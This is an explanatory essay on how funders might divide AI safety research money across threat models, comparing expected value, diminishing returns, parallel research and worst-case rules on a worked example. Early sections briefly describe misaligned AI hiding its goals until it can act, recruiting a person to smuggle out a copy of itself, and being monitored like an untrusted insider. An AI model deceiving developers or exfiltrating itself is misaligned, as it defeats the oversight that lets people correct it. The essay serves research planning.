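# Expected value, minimax regret and robust rules for dividing AI safety research money

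## The funding decision and the example used throughout

AI safety research aims to lower the chance that advanced artificial intelligence causes severe harm, including, at the extreme, human extinction. Charitable foundations, governments and AI companies fund it. Researchers disagree about how such harm would come about, so funders must divide money among several possible dangers without knowing which are real. In standard decision theory, the study of rational choice in philosophy and economics, the funder estimates how likely each danger is and how much good the money would do against it, then picks the division with the best average result. Critics, many of them in operations research (the use of mathematics in planning and management), reply that the estimates are sometimes too poor to base a decision on. They look for a choice that turns out tolerably well under several different accounts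 of the future.

### Threats, research and a fixed budget

A *threat model* is an account of how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, specific enough that a reader can tell which research would help. In one threat model, a developer trains a system that pursues goals nobody intended, and the system hides this until it can act on them. In another, the system does what its users ask, including helping one of them with a biological weapon. In a third, slower one, every system works as designed, but companies and governments hand over so many decisions to AI that people lose any real say. A reliable way of catching an AI system in a lie would help a great deal with the first threat, but it would do little about the weapon and perhaps nothing about the slow loss of control.

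*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) bases Google DeepMind's safety plan on this kind of sorting. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that matches skilled people across most tasks.) The paper groups dangers into four areas by the measures that would counter them. In misuse, a human user is the adversary. In misalignment, the AI system knowingly acts against its developer's intent. Mistakes are harms the system causes unknowingly, and structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, with no single one at fault. The plan for misuse is to test models for dangerous capabilities, restrict access to them and guard them from theft. The plan for misalignment is to improve the oversight models get in training, then monitor them as a company would monitor an untrusted insider.

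Shah and colleagues identify four areas and set two of them aside. They argue that ordinary safety engineering should handle most mistakes, and that structural risks often need new norms or institutions that a developer cannot supply. An *allocation* is the set of shares that the threat models get from a research budget. Shares can be zero, and two of theirs are. Research programmes in the wider field are also spread unevenly. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), a catalogue of research programmes, lists 24 under the difficulty of specifying human values and 6 under the tendency of goal-directed systems to resist shutdown. Programmes differ in size, so these counts are a poor guide to how money is divided.

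A funder with a fixed budget for the year can give more to one threat only by giving less to others. In February 2026 the organisers of a summit on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a comparably permanent loss) asked attendees whether each kind of threat should get more or fewer resources, and published the answers of 59 of them as the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*. Of the 59, 43 wanted more for AI-enabled human takeover, where people use AI to set up something like a permanent authoritarian state. On takeover by misaligned AI, the average answer leaned very slightly towards less, though respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more. One commenter guessed that some respondents had voted to expand nearly everything while others had assumed a fixed total, as a funder must.

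### Risk and deep uncertainty

People disagree about how likely each threat is. If they agreed, dividing the money would be a matter of arithmetic. *Here's how AI could kill us all*, a September 2026 Axios explainer, reported that there is no scientific way to determine the odds that AI kills off humanity. Insiders use p(doom) to mean a best guess at the probability of catastrophe, but they do not all mean the same catastrophe. Attendees of the 2026 summit put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 anywhere from 5 to 95 percent, with a median of 25. The organisers conceded that their sample probably leans towards people who already take these risks seriously. This makes the width of the range more striking, since one would expect such a group to agree more than the public does.

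For a funder, the total risk matters less than how it divides among threats. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) asked 75 researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to spread probability over five well-known threat models and a catch-all "other". The median answers for the five were close, between 10 and 12.5 percent each, but individual answers varied widely. Each of the five got 70 percent or more from at least one respondent, and 77 percent of respondents gave at least one scenario 5 percent or less. Most respondents therefore did not think the five threats about equally likely, as the medians alone would suggest. Respondents also had low confidence in their answers, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. The survey dates from 2020 and its scenarios have aged, but the 2026 dispute over resources suggests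 that the disagreement remains.

Some of the disagreement may come from unfamiliarity with the field. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed AI experts and found that many who were highly skilled in machine learning had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. But unfamiliarity cannot explain all of it. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. More reading would not settle that kind of dispute, at least not before the money has to be allocated.

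Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, proposed keeping "risk" for uncertainty that one can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind one cannot. A roulette player faces risk because the odds can be calculated, and so, more or less, does an insurer with a million drivers. Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel (2013), in *Deep Uncertainty*, an entry in an encyclopedia of operations research, replaced Knight's two categories with five levels. At the second level, analysts can attach probabilities to the possible futures. At the third, they can only rank those futures by likelihood. At the fourth, they can "enumerate multiple plausible alternatives without being able to rank" them by likelihood, and at the fifth, they know only that they do not know.

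From here on, *deep uncertainty* means the fourth level, where people can list the possible states of affairs but have no agreed probabilities for them. Walker and colleagues say people may fail to rank these states either because they lack knowledge about how the system works or because decision makers cannot agree on a ranking. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* extends the idea beyond probabilities to cases where experts do not know, or cannot agree on, how a system works or how to value its outcomes.

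A funder in deep uncertainty can still write down three probabilities that add up to one. The dispute is over whether to treat them like the odds on a roulette wheel or as one person's view in a field where equally informed people disagree. There are also intermediate cases. Thoma's *Decision Theory* separates ignorance, where an agent cannot assign probabilities at all, from ambiguity, where the agent can assign them to some possibilities but not others. A funder with decent evidence about misuse and almost none about misaligned systems would face ambiguity.

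### Three threats and a budget of one

The rules for dividing the money are easiest to compare on an example small enough to work by hand. A funder has a budget of 1, which could stand for a million dollars or a hundred million, and three threat models, A, B and C. Exactly one of them is real. Threat A is real in *world* A, threat B in world B, and threat C in world C. The funder's *best guess*, meaning the set of probabilities it finds most credible, is 0.5 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.2 for C.

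Probabilities alone do not settle where money should go. As Sarma and colleagues point out, a decision maker who is told that an event has a 20 percent chance of happening still has little idea whether a given action would change that chance. The example therefore also specifies how much research on each danger would reduce the risk of catastrophe. If A is real, spending the whole budget on research into A lowers the risk by 10 percentage points, say from 30 percent to 20. Spending it all on B lowers the risk by 8 points if B is real, and spending it all on C lowers it by 6 if C is real. These figures are not estimates of actual dangers, and the letters do not stand for particular threats.

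A *payoff table* sets out how much good each allocation does in each world. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, calls it a state-consequence matrix and notes that formal decision models can start only once somebody has drawn one up. Here the entries are percentage points of catastrophe risk removed:

| Allocation | World A (best guess 0.5) | World B (best guess 0.3) | World C (best guess 0.2) |
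|---|---|---|---|
| Everything to A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Everything to B | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Everything to C | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Half to A, half to B | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Any shares *a*, *b*, *c* adding up to 1 | 10*a* | 8*b* | 6*c* |

In the first three rows, the funder is *concentrating*, which means giving all or nearly all of the budget to one threat model. *Spreading* means giving substantial shares to several threat models, such as the two in the fourth row. The last row covers the funder's *menu*, the set of all allocations open to the funder.

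Two measures of an allocation come up again and again. Its *expected value* is the good it does in each world, weighted by that world's probability and added up. An allocation that removed 4 points in one world and 2 in another, with the two worlds equally likely, would have an expected value of 3. In the example, with *p* for the probability of each world, the formula is

expected value = *p*(A) × 10*a* + *p*(B) × 8*b* + *p*(C) × 6*c*.

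An allocation's *regret* in a given world is the gap between what it achieves and what the best available allocation would have achieved. If B turns out to be real, the best allocation removes 8 points and an even split between A and B removes 4, so the split's regret in world B is 4. Mogensen and Thorstad (2020), in *Tough enough?*, note that analysts also measure regret as a fraction of the best achievable result, here one half. The two measures can rank allocations differently when the possible gain varies between worlds, as it does across these three.

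The example makes three assumptions to simplify the arithmetic, and all are false to some degree. The first is that each *returns curve*, which shows how the good done by a line of research grows with the money put into it, is a straight line, so a quarter of the budget buys a quarter of the benefit and the last dollar does as much as the first. Real returns probably diminish. In memos written for the 2026 summit, attendees broadly agreed that the field is short of talented people more than it is short of funds. If so, funders who put a large sum into one threat will soon be competing for the same few researchers, and each further dollar will do less.

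The assumption that only one threat is real is even cruder. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. On the experts' average estimates, 18 of the 24 had at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030 if current practices continued. A catastrophe here could mean a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in damage, a much lower bar than extinction. If those 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10 percent chance, the chance of two or more catastrophes would be about 55 percent. The risks are surely not independent, but these estimates are hard to reconcile with only one threat being real.

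The zeros in the table also rule out transfer, meaning that research on one threat does nothing against another. Shah and colleagues divide the risks into four areas that come closer than most to justifying those zeros, but they say the areas overlap. For example, a misaligned system could recruit a malicious person to help it smuggle out a copy of itself. Their plans against both misuse and misalignment include monitoring, and they expect techniques for training a model towards any chosen target to give regulators a tool for addressing structural risks.

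The table also assumes that the funder's choice does not affect which world is real. Helgeson mentions this independence as the kind of condition that decision models build in, and it seems safe enough for a funder of research. The assumption that the list of worlds is complete is more doubtful. "Other scenarios" had the highest median of any option in the survey by Clarke and colleagues, at 20 percent, and the example has no column for it.

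The rules a funder might apply to this table differ in the inputs they need. Expected value needs a probability for every world. Some cautious variants accept a range, so a funder who will say only that A's probability lies between 0.3 and 0.6 can still compare allocations. Robust decision making, a procedure for testing plans by simulation in many possible futures, also works from ranges. Two other rules need no probabilities, only the list of worlds and the payoffs. *Maximin* picks the allocation whose worst result is best, and *minimax regret* picks the allocation whose largest regret is smallest. *Robust satisficing* favours the plan that reaches a set standard in the widest range of worlds, so the funder must also decide what counts as good enough.

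## When expected value concentrates money and when it spreads it

### One winner under straight-line returns

On the funder's best guess, the expected value is 5*a* + 2.4*b* + 1.2*c*. Each coefficient is a threat's *weight*, its probability multiplied by its payoff. The whole budget would remove an average of 5 points of risk if spent on A, 2.4 if spent on B and 1.2 if spent on C. Moving a tenth of the budget from A to B loses 0.5 of a point and gains 0.24. Because the returns curves are straight lines, each further tenth moved loses just as much, so the funder should give A everything. An even split between A and B has an expected value of 3.7, and equal thirds have about 2.9.

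Different figures might favor a different recipient, but expected value would still favor only one, barring a tie. In *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, Buchak (2023) considers a donor with $200 and two charities. Every $100 does either 1 or 2 units of good, depending on how effective the charity turns out to be. Let *p* be the chance that the first charity is the effective kind and *q* the chance that the second is. The expected good is 2 + 2*p* from giving $200 to the first, 2 + 2*q* from giving $200 to the second, and 2 + *p* + *q* from giving $100 to each. The value of the split is always halfway between the other two, so it equals them when *p* and *q* are equal and is otherwise lower than the better one.

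A small change in probability can also move the whole budget. If C's probability stays at 0.2, A keeps all the money as long as its own probability is above about 0.36. At 0.35 for A and 0.45 for B, the weights are 3.5 and 3.6, and every dollar moves to B. Near the switching point the two choices are almost equally good, so a funder who picks the wrong one loses about 0.1 of a point in expectation, however many dollars have moved. That should partly reassure funders, who may well find the jump alarming because nobody can defend probabilities of this kind to two decimal places.

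Averaging over all the worlds is different from planning as if the most probable threat were real, which is how people sometimes understand "go with your best guess". In the example, both methods lead to A. But suppose that research on B would remove 20 points instead of 8. World A is still the most likely, so a funder who plans for the most likely world still gives everything to A. A funder who averages compares 0.5 × 10 = 5 with 0.3 × 20 = 6 and gives everything to B, even though it thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the threat isn't real. This is reasonable, just as it is reasonable to insure a house against fire without expecting one.

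Baker, Olaleye and Aleluia Reis (2015), in *Decision Frameworks and the investment in R&D*, make the same point about government spending on energy research. They warn that the best decision under uncertainty may be neither close to the best decision for the central case nor an average of the best decisions for each case. They cite a model of solar research in which a planner who was sure of the future would invest heavily at first and then very little. When the model allowed for uncertainty, the best plan was to invest moderately at first and then heavily.

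### The argument for a single recipient

According to Mogensen and Thorstad, the philosopher John Broome concedes that the evidence on climate change does not settle how likely the various outcomes are. He still advises policymakers to assign precise probabilities, based on a subjective best guess, and maximise expected value: "do your best with probabilities and values". He argues that expected value theory has very good foundations and that poor inputs do not make the theory wrong.

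Mogensen and Thorstad explain why others reject relying on a single guess at the probabilities. A plan that is best on that guess may be poor, or even catastrophic in expectation, on other probabilities that the evidence also allows. In the running example, suppose the funder gives everything to A, but a better-informed person would have put A at 0.3 and B at 0.5. A is then worth 3 points and B is worth 4, so the funder loses 1 point by guessing badly. The loss is limited because no payoff in the table is negative, so at worst the money does nothing. The objection has more force where a plan can do harm, as a climate policy can, or as safety research might if it also helped developers build more dangerous systems. Some rules respond by using a whole set of probabilities instead of one guess, and those belong with the worst-case rules.

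Another argument for concentrating is that individual gifts are small. Landsburg (1997), in the *Slate* article *Giving your all*, argued that individual donors should therefore give to one cause. Even if a charity's returns diminish steeply as its budget grows, a gift of $100 changes a budget of millions so little that the last dollar does practically as much good as the first. The reasoning about threat A then applies, and everything should go wherever a dollar does most. Landsburg's example is a donor who plans to give to both the aid agency CARE and the American Cancer Society. If the donor chose CARE first, learning that a stranger had also given to CARE would not change that choice, so the donor's own gift, which is no larger, should not change it either. A post on Econlib (2008), an economics site, allows an exception for people who are both extremely wealthy and extremely generous,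 because only they could give enough to turn the world's most important cause into the second most important.

Many people split their gifts anyway, to be sure of having done some good. The Ethical Economist, a blog, says this puts the donor's own satisfaction ahead of the good of the world, and supports the charge with an example from *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022). A fair coin decides how well the world goes. If the donor does nothing, the world is worth 10 on heads and 0 on tails. Charity 1 adds 10 either way, which makes the world worth 20 or 10. Charity 2 adds 1 on heads and 21 on tails, which makes it worth 11 or 21. A donor who hates the thought of making almost no difference picks charity 1. But charity 2 gives the world an even chance of 21 or 11, which is better than an even chance of 20 or 10. Anyone who cared about how the world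 goes, and did not mind which side of the coin brought the good result, would choose charity 2.

Buchak thinks a rational person need not be neutral about risk. Under her theory, risk-weighted expected utility, a person may weight a gain by less than its probability, for example by the probability squared. Splitting the money equally between A and B gives a 0.8 chance of removing at least 4 points and a 0.5 chance of removing one more, so for this person it scores 0.64 × 4 + 0.25 × 1 = 2.81. Giving everything to A scores 0.25 × 10 = 2.5. This person therefore prefers the split, although its plain expected value is 3.7, compared with 5 for giving everything to A.

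That calculation values the points of risk removed for their own sake. If what matters is whether the catastrophe happens, there are only two outcomes, and Buchak's formula ranks allocations only by the chance of the better one. Squaring that chance does not change the ranking, so giving everything to A is again best in the example. The funder then has a reason to spread only if it cares about its own contribution or if some catastrophes are much worse than others. Buchak accepts that a donor's risk aversion may not call for spreading when the world is already a gamble, and lists wanting to make a difference oneself among the remaining motives. Snowden (2015) argues that risk aversion does not give a purely altruistic agent a good reason to give to several charities, and the arithmetic supports this when all that matters is whether the catastrophe happens.

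### When the winning estimate is too high

The analysis so far has treated the weights of 5, 2.4 and 1.2 as exact, but they are estimates, and the largest of several estimates is likely to be too large. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that this happens even when each estimate is unbiased. An option can rank first because it is good or because the error in its estimate was favourable, and picking the top one selects for both. Someone who always chooses the highest estimate should therefore expect the results to fall short of the estimates on average.

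In Smith and Winkler's simplest case, three options are all truly worth zero, and each estimate has a typical error (standard deviation) of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. This expected disappointment shrinks when the options truly differ, though less quickly than the original paper reported, because its simulation contained a mistake that Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected. With true values one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 first printed, and the chooser picks the best option 73 percent of the time. At two standard deviations, the disappointment is 0.21 and the chooser is right 92 percent of the time. A typical error of about 2.5 points in each weight would put threats A and B roughly one standard deviation apart. An error of that size seems modest for research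 on dangers that have not yet appeared.

Smith and Winkler's remedy still maximises expected value, but adjusts the estimates first. The funder starts with a view of how much good such research usually does (a *prior*) and moves each estimate part of the way towards it, moving noisier estimates further. The fraction of the gap that remains is the variance of the prior divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the estimate's error. Suppose that lines of safety research typically remove 1 point for the whole budget. If the prior and the error have equal variance, half of each gap remains, and the weights fall from 5, 2.4 and 1.2 to 3, 1.7 and 1.1. The order is the same, so A still gets the whole budget. Now suppose that A's estimate is the noisiest, with an error variance four times that of the prior, while the error variance for B and C is a quarter of the prior's. A keeps a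 fifth of its gap and falls to 1.8, while B keeps four fifths and falls only to 2.1, so B gets the whole budget.

Statisticians had reached the same remedy in a different way. The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) describes an almost never cited paper on decision trees that appeared a year after Smith and Winkler's, overlapped with it heavily and also used hierarchical Bayesian methods.

Shrinking the estimates can change which option is best, but if returns are linear, one option still gets the whole budget. The curse is a reason to distrust large estimates that rest on little evidence, such as B's payoff of 20, which would need to shrink only a little for the budget to go back to A. It is not a direct reason to fund both. Shrinking the estimates also requires a prior and an estimate of how noisy they are. Under deep uncertainty, people who cannot agree on the probability of a threat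 may not agree on those either.

### Diminishing returns

A funder maximizing expected value spreads its money when returns diminish, meaning that the first dollars into a line of research do more than later ones. A's advantage over B then shrinks as A's share grows, and at some point the next dollar does more in B. The allocation is best when the next dollar would do equally well in every funded line, since otherwise moving a dollar would help.

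How far the money spreads depends on how sharply the curves bend. If the good done grows with the logarithm of the share, every doubling of the money adds the same amount, and the next dollar in a line with weight *w* and share *s* is worth *w*/*s*. Setting this equal across the three lines makes the shares proportional to the weights. If the good done grows with the square root of the share instead, the next dollar is worth *w*/(2√*s*), and the shares are proportional to the squares of the weights. The table gives the resulting shares in percent and includes a curve that is nearly straight.

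| How the good done grows with the share *s* | Shares proportional to | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a straight line | (everything to the largest weight) | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| As *s* to the power 0.75 | weight to the fourth power | 95 | 5 | under 1 |
| As the square root of *s* | weight squared | 78 | 18 | 4 |
| As the logarithm of *s* | weight | 58 | 28 | 14 |

Under square-root returns, the best split has an expected value of 5.67, compared with 5.00 for giving everything to A and 4.97 for equal thirds. A funder who ignored the probabilities and payoffs and split the money equally would therefore do about as well as one who used them to pick a single option, and both would have an expected value about an eighth below that of the best split.

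Diminishing returns also keep the allocation from jumping when estimates change. When the probabilities moved from 0.5 and 0.3 to 0.35 and 0.45, the funder with linear returns moved its whole budget from A to B. Under logarithmic returns, the shares move only from 58, 28 and 14 percent to 42, 43 and 14 percent. With the original probabilities and a payoff of 20 for B, they are 41, 49 and 10 percent. When returns diminish, maximizing expected value with ordinary best guesses therefore gives much of what people want from a rule designed for uncertainty.

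Cotton-Barratt argues for the logarithmic curve in a series of essays on setting research priorities. Suppose a field has many separate problems whose difficulty ranges over several orders of magnitude and whose value has little to do with their difficulty. If researchers solve the easiest problems first, they meet about as many that take 10 to 100 units of work as take 100 to 1,000. The second group brings the same total benefit as the first but takes ten times as much work, so multiplying the budget by a given factor always does roughly the same amount of good. Cotton-Barratt tested this on a made-up field of 100 equally valuable problems, each 5 percent harder than the last, with researchers working on all of them at once. After 1,000 units of effort, the next unit was worth about a quarter of what it had been worth after 200, compared with a fifth under the logarithmic rule.

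The rule fit less well later on. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units, the value of the next unit fell by a factor of only 1.4, where the rule predicts 2, because few problems were left by then. Cotton-Barratt warns that the rule can fail near the beginning and end of a field, and parts of AI safety are surely near the beginning. The pure logarithm also makes the first dollar into an empty line infinitely valuable, which is artificial. Every threat with any probability therefore gets some money, and C's 14 percent does not come from evidence about C.

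A single hard problem can behave in a similar way. The Global Priorities Project, a research group, considers a problem whose difficulty is unknown across several orders of magnitude, so that each doubling of effort adds about the same chance of solving it. This no longer holds when part of the work is predictable. If a solution needs 1,000 units of routine effort plus an unknown amount of insight, the first 999 units cannot produce it.

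Other problems have no bend in their returns. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives the example of a pile of rubbish, where twice the work clears twice the rubbish. The same essay quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming, who said nobody at Bell Labs worked on time travel or antigravity because there was no "attack", meaning no way to start. AI safety may include both kinds of problem. Paying more people to check a system's outputs looks something like clearing rubbish, while for the slow loss of human control it is hard to say what the first funded project should be.

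### Start-up costs

A line of research often has to pay for a team, tools and computing before it produces anything. Suppose each line in the example has such a start-up cost, and square-root returns begin only after it is paid. Opening a second line then uses money that could have gone to the first. If the start-up cost is below about 4 percent of the budget, the funder should still back all three threats. Between 4 and about 16 percent it should drop C, and above that it should give everything to A. At a start-up cost of 20 percent, A alone has an expected value of 4.47, A and B together have 4.30, and all three have 3.59.

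The size of the funder's budget therefore matters as well as its opinions. A start-up cost of $2 million is a fifth of a $10 million budget but a fiftieth of a $100 million one. Funders with these two budgets would disagree about C and B even if they shared the same best guess and the same view of the returns. Thresholds also mean that a small mistake can waste a whole grant, since a grant just short of what a team needs may achieve nothing. A funder who makes many small grants to be safe can end up below the threshold in every line of research.

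### Threats that are real together

The running example assumes that exactly one threat is real. If two independent threats are real, humanity has to survive both, and the chance of doing so is the product of the chances of surviving each. Suppose that spending a share *x* of the budget on the first threat gives a survival chance of *x* against it, and spending the rest on the second gives a survival chance of 1 − *x*. The product *x*(1 − *x*) is zero if either threat gets all the money and highest, at 0.25, with an even split. Maximizing expected value therefore spreads the money, even though each survival chance rises linearly with spending.

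When survival chances multiply, a given reduction in risk also raises the overall chance most if it goes to the threat we are least likely to survive. Take two threats with survival chances of 10 and 50 percent, which give an overall chance of 5 percent. Raising the first by 5 points makes the overall chance 7.5 percent, while raising the second by 20 points makes it only 7 percent. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* reports experiments in which 2,072 participants divided resources among several risks. They responded sensibly to how much the resources would reduce each risk, but gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive.

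How much of this carries over depends on how large the risks are. A post by Elga on the EA Forum, a discussion site about doing the most good with money and time, used an example with three catastrophes. The chances of surviving them were 2, 9 and 43 percent, or less than a tenth of a percent overall. A commenter thought the real chance of surviving the near future was close to 100 percent. With risks that small, the product of the survival chances is almost the same as one minus the sum of the risks, so the funder can go back to adding up reductions. Leaving diminishing returns aside, all the money then goes to the largest reduction per dollar.

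Many people who fund AI safety hold views between those two. Suppose that A and B are both real, that each carries a 30 percent risk of catastrophe, and that spending the whole budget on one threat would cut A's risk by 10 percentage points or B's by 8. Without any research, the chance of surviving both is 49 percent. Giving everything to A is narrowly best, raising that chance to 56 percent, compared with 55.5 percent for an even split and 54.6 percent for giving everything to B. If each threat instead carries an 80 percent risk, which is close to the most pessimistic answers at the 2026 summit, the best allocation is three quarters to A and one quarter to B. This gives a 6.05 percent chance of survival, compared with 6.00 percent for giving everything to A.

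Multiplying the chances of surviving each risk gives a strong reason to spread money only when the research budget accounts for most of humanity's chance of survival, as in the *x*(1 − *x*) case. When the budget changes each risk by a few percentage points, the multiplication matters less than the shape of the returns curves.

### Several attempts at one problem

Even within a single threat model, funding only one research agenda may be a mistake. Suppose two agendas address threat A, with 30 and 20 percent chances of success, and only one needs to succeed. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44 percent. If each agenda costs half the budget, the funder should back both unless doubling the money for the first would raise its chance above 44 percent.

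The 44 percent figure assumes that the two agendas succeed or fail independently. If they can never both succeed, the chance that one does is 50 percent. If the second succeeds only when the first does too, the chance is 30 percent, and funding the second doesn't raise it. Two methods for reading a model's internal workings may well fail for the same reason, in which case funding both is closer to making one attempt than two.

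The economics of such parallel attempts comes from military research. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, a RAND memorandum, recommended them to the US Air Force when the technical advance it wanted was large, nobody knew which approach was best, and prototypes cost little compared with the whole system. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, goes through a numerical example that Nelson published in 1961. Each prototype of a new fighter aircraft costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 0.4 chance of being a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise it is a poor one, which needs another $100 million and 50 months. Building one prototype leads to an expected total of $90 million and 58 months, and building two in parallel reduces this to $88 million and 50.8 months. A third prototype costs more money than it saves, but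 it is worth building if each month of delay costs $1 million.

Scherer points out that Nelson left out the option of trying the designs one after another. The Air Force could build one prototype, go ahead if it was good, and otherwise start on a second and then a third. That costs $80.4 million in expectation, less than any of the parallel plans, and takes 65.7 months. So the main reason to run attempts in parallel is to save time. For a threat decades away, a funder could sensibly try agendas in turn and learn from each failure, but a funder who expects dangerous systems within a few years doesn't have time to do that.

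Scherer also finds that the best number of parallel attempts rises with the value of success and falls as each attempt becomes more likely to succeed. Preventing a catastrophe would be very valuable, and most agendas have a low chance of doing it.

The most famous case is the atomic bomb programme. American officials at first backed five ways of producing the material for a bomb, each expected in 1942 to cost about $100 million, and took four of them into production. The ranking of the five methods' prospects changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Centrifugal separation was one of the favourites in December 1941, but it proved intractable, and officials cancelled its production plant less than a year later. A programme that had put everything into that method would have had to start again. This is a single case, and people remember it because it succeeded, but it shows how quickly an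 expert ranking can go out of date once work begins.

This reasoning does not apply to the choice between threats. Attempts at the same problem are partial substitutes, so a second success adds little, whereas research on threat A and research on threat B pay off in different worlds. A funder could give everything to threat A because of A's weight and still divide that money among four agendas. Someone looking at its list of grants might mistake that division for doubt about which threat is real.

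### Money from other funders

Returns depend on the total funding a line of research receives, whoever gives it. Suppose that returns are logarithmic and that other funders already support A with 2 units, B with 0.3 and C with 0.1, where one unit is the funder's own budget. The next dollar is worth the weight divided by the existing funding: 2.5 in A, 8 in B and 12 in C. A small donor, with up to a twentieth of a unit, should give all of it to C, even though C is the least likely threat and has the smallest payoff. The funder with a whole unit should put 0.63 into B, 0.37 into C and nothing into A. The next dollar is then worth about 2.6 in both B and C, just above the 2.5 it is worth in A.

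So a funder can believe that A is the most important threat and be right to give it nothing. Its grants show where it thinks the gaps are, so an outsider can't infer from them which threat it considers most important. The same example shows how a field's money can be spread out even when each small donor follows the advice to concentrate. Giving What We Can's *Should you only donate to one charity?* describes donors who each fund the best available charity until it has no room for more money, after which the next donors move on to the second best.

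Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, makes a similar distinction. He argues that the most persuasive reasons for giving to several charities apply much more to large grant-making institutions than to ordinary donors. An institution has to account for diminishing returns when its grants are large enough to lower the value of further funding for a line of research, but a $100 donation is too small for this to matter.

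The scheme works only if donors can see what the others have done. Suppose the funder's unit belongs instead to twenty small donors who see the same figures and decide on the same day. They all give to C, which then has 1.1 units. C's next dollar is worth about 1.1, while B's is still worth 8. One commenter on the Ethical Economist's post objects that the advice to give to a single charity can fail when donors reason almost identically, returns diminish and nobody coordinates. Another suggests that individuals divide their gifts in the proportions they would like for the whole community, which gives up some value for a single donor but keeps everyone from funding the same charity. Donors who give in turn and publish each grant before the next decision would end up close to the split that the single large funder chose.

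Neglect by other funders can also become an excuse for backing weak projects, as the same commenter fears. In the example, C's next dollar is worth 12 only if the weight of 1.2 is correct and the other funders have overlooked C. They may have looked at it and decided it was worth less. Another commenter on that post suggests finding out why funders who could have supported a neglected project did not, before backing it. If they considered it and declined, that is evidence about its quality, and the donor should lower their estimate.

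## Worst-case rules and the argument for equal shares

Every calculation so far has used a probability for each threat. Maximin uses only the payoff table and picks the allocation whose worst result is best. Giving everything to A removes 10 points of risk in world A and none in worlds B and C, so its worst result is zero. Any other allocation that leaves out a threat also has a worst result of zero, because the omitted threat may be the real one.

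To do better, the funder has to make the three results equal. If one were lower than the others, moving a little money towards it would raise the worst result. Setting 10*a* = 8*b* = 6*c* makes the shares proportional to 1/10, 1/8 and 1/6, or about 26 percent for A, 32 for B and 43 for C. This allocation removes 2.55 points of risk whichever threat is real, so its expected value is 2.55 whatever the probabilities. In return for this guarantee, the funder gives up about half of the 5 points it would expect from giving everything to A.

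C gets the most money because research achieves least there, so reaching the same result takes more spending. If research on C removed only 1 point instead of 6, C's share would rise to 82 percent and the guaranteed result would fall to 0.82. The calculation doesn't use C's probability, so a funder who thought C was a one-in-a-million possibility would give it the same share. Diminishing returns also shift money toward C. With square-root returns, the shares are 19, 29 and 52 percent.

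Maximin spreads money here only because the table measures the benefit of research. Suppose the funder instead applies the rule to the chance of avoiding catastrophe, and that without research the risk is 30 percent in world A, 20 percent in B and 10 percent in C. Giving everything to A makes the chances of avoiding catastrophe 80, 80 and 90 percent. Moving any money out of A would lower the chance in A below 80 percent, so the funder gives A everything. A funder who applies a worst-case rule to final outcomes concentrates money on the worst world for as long as it stays the worst.

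Planning for the worst case makes most sense against an opponent who can see the plan. Someone seeking help with a weapon will try whichever safeguard is weakest, so a funder choosing among defences against misuse has good reason to strengthen the weakest one. But a funder who applies maximin across threat models plans as if an opponent will read the list of grants and then choose whether threat A, B or C is real, and nobody makes that choice.

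### Keeping several views

A milder rule, *maxmin expected utility*, lets the funder keep some information about probabilities. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989) proposed it in *Maxmin expected utility with non-unique prior*. Under this rule, a person who takes several views seriously, each a complete set of probabilities, should calculate an option's expected value on each view and judge the option by the lowest. Maximin is the special case in which the person takes every possible view seriously, including those that make one world certain.

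Suppose the funder takes two views seriously: its best guess of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for A, B and C, and a colleague's view of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. Giving everything to A is worth 5 on the first view and 3 on the second, so its worst case is 3. Giving everything to B is worth 2.4 and 4, so its worst case is 2.4. Putting about 44 percent into A and the rest into B is worth about 3.56 on both views, and no allocation has a better worst case. C gets nothing because giving everything to C is worth only 1.2 on both views.

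Gilboa and Schmeidler derived their rule from conditions on a person's preferences. One of them, uncertainty aversion, requires that if a person is indifferent between two options, a mixture of the two is at least as good as either. If returns are linear, splitting a budget between two threats is such a mixture. A funder who accepts this condition therefore accepts that spreading between equally good options never hurts, so someone who doubts that spreading is worthwhile will doubt the condition too.

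The rule does not always lead the funder to spread its money. Suppose the funder gives its best guess a weight of 1 − *e* and allows the remaining *e* to fall on any world. Giving everything to A then scores 5(1 − *e*), while the maximin shares score 2.55 whatever *e* is. No other allocation beats both, so the funder gives A everything until *e* reaches about 49 percent and then switches to the maximin shares. A funder with serious doubts about its best guess can therefore apply a cautious rule and still make the same grants as if it fully trusted that guess.

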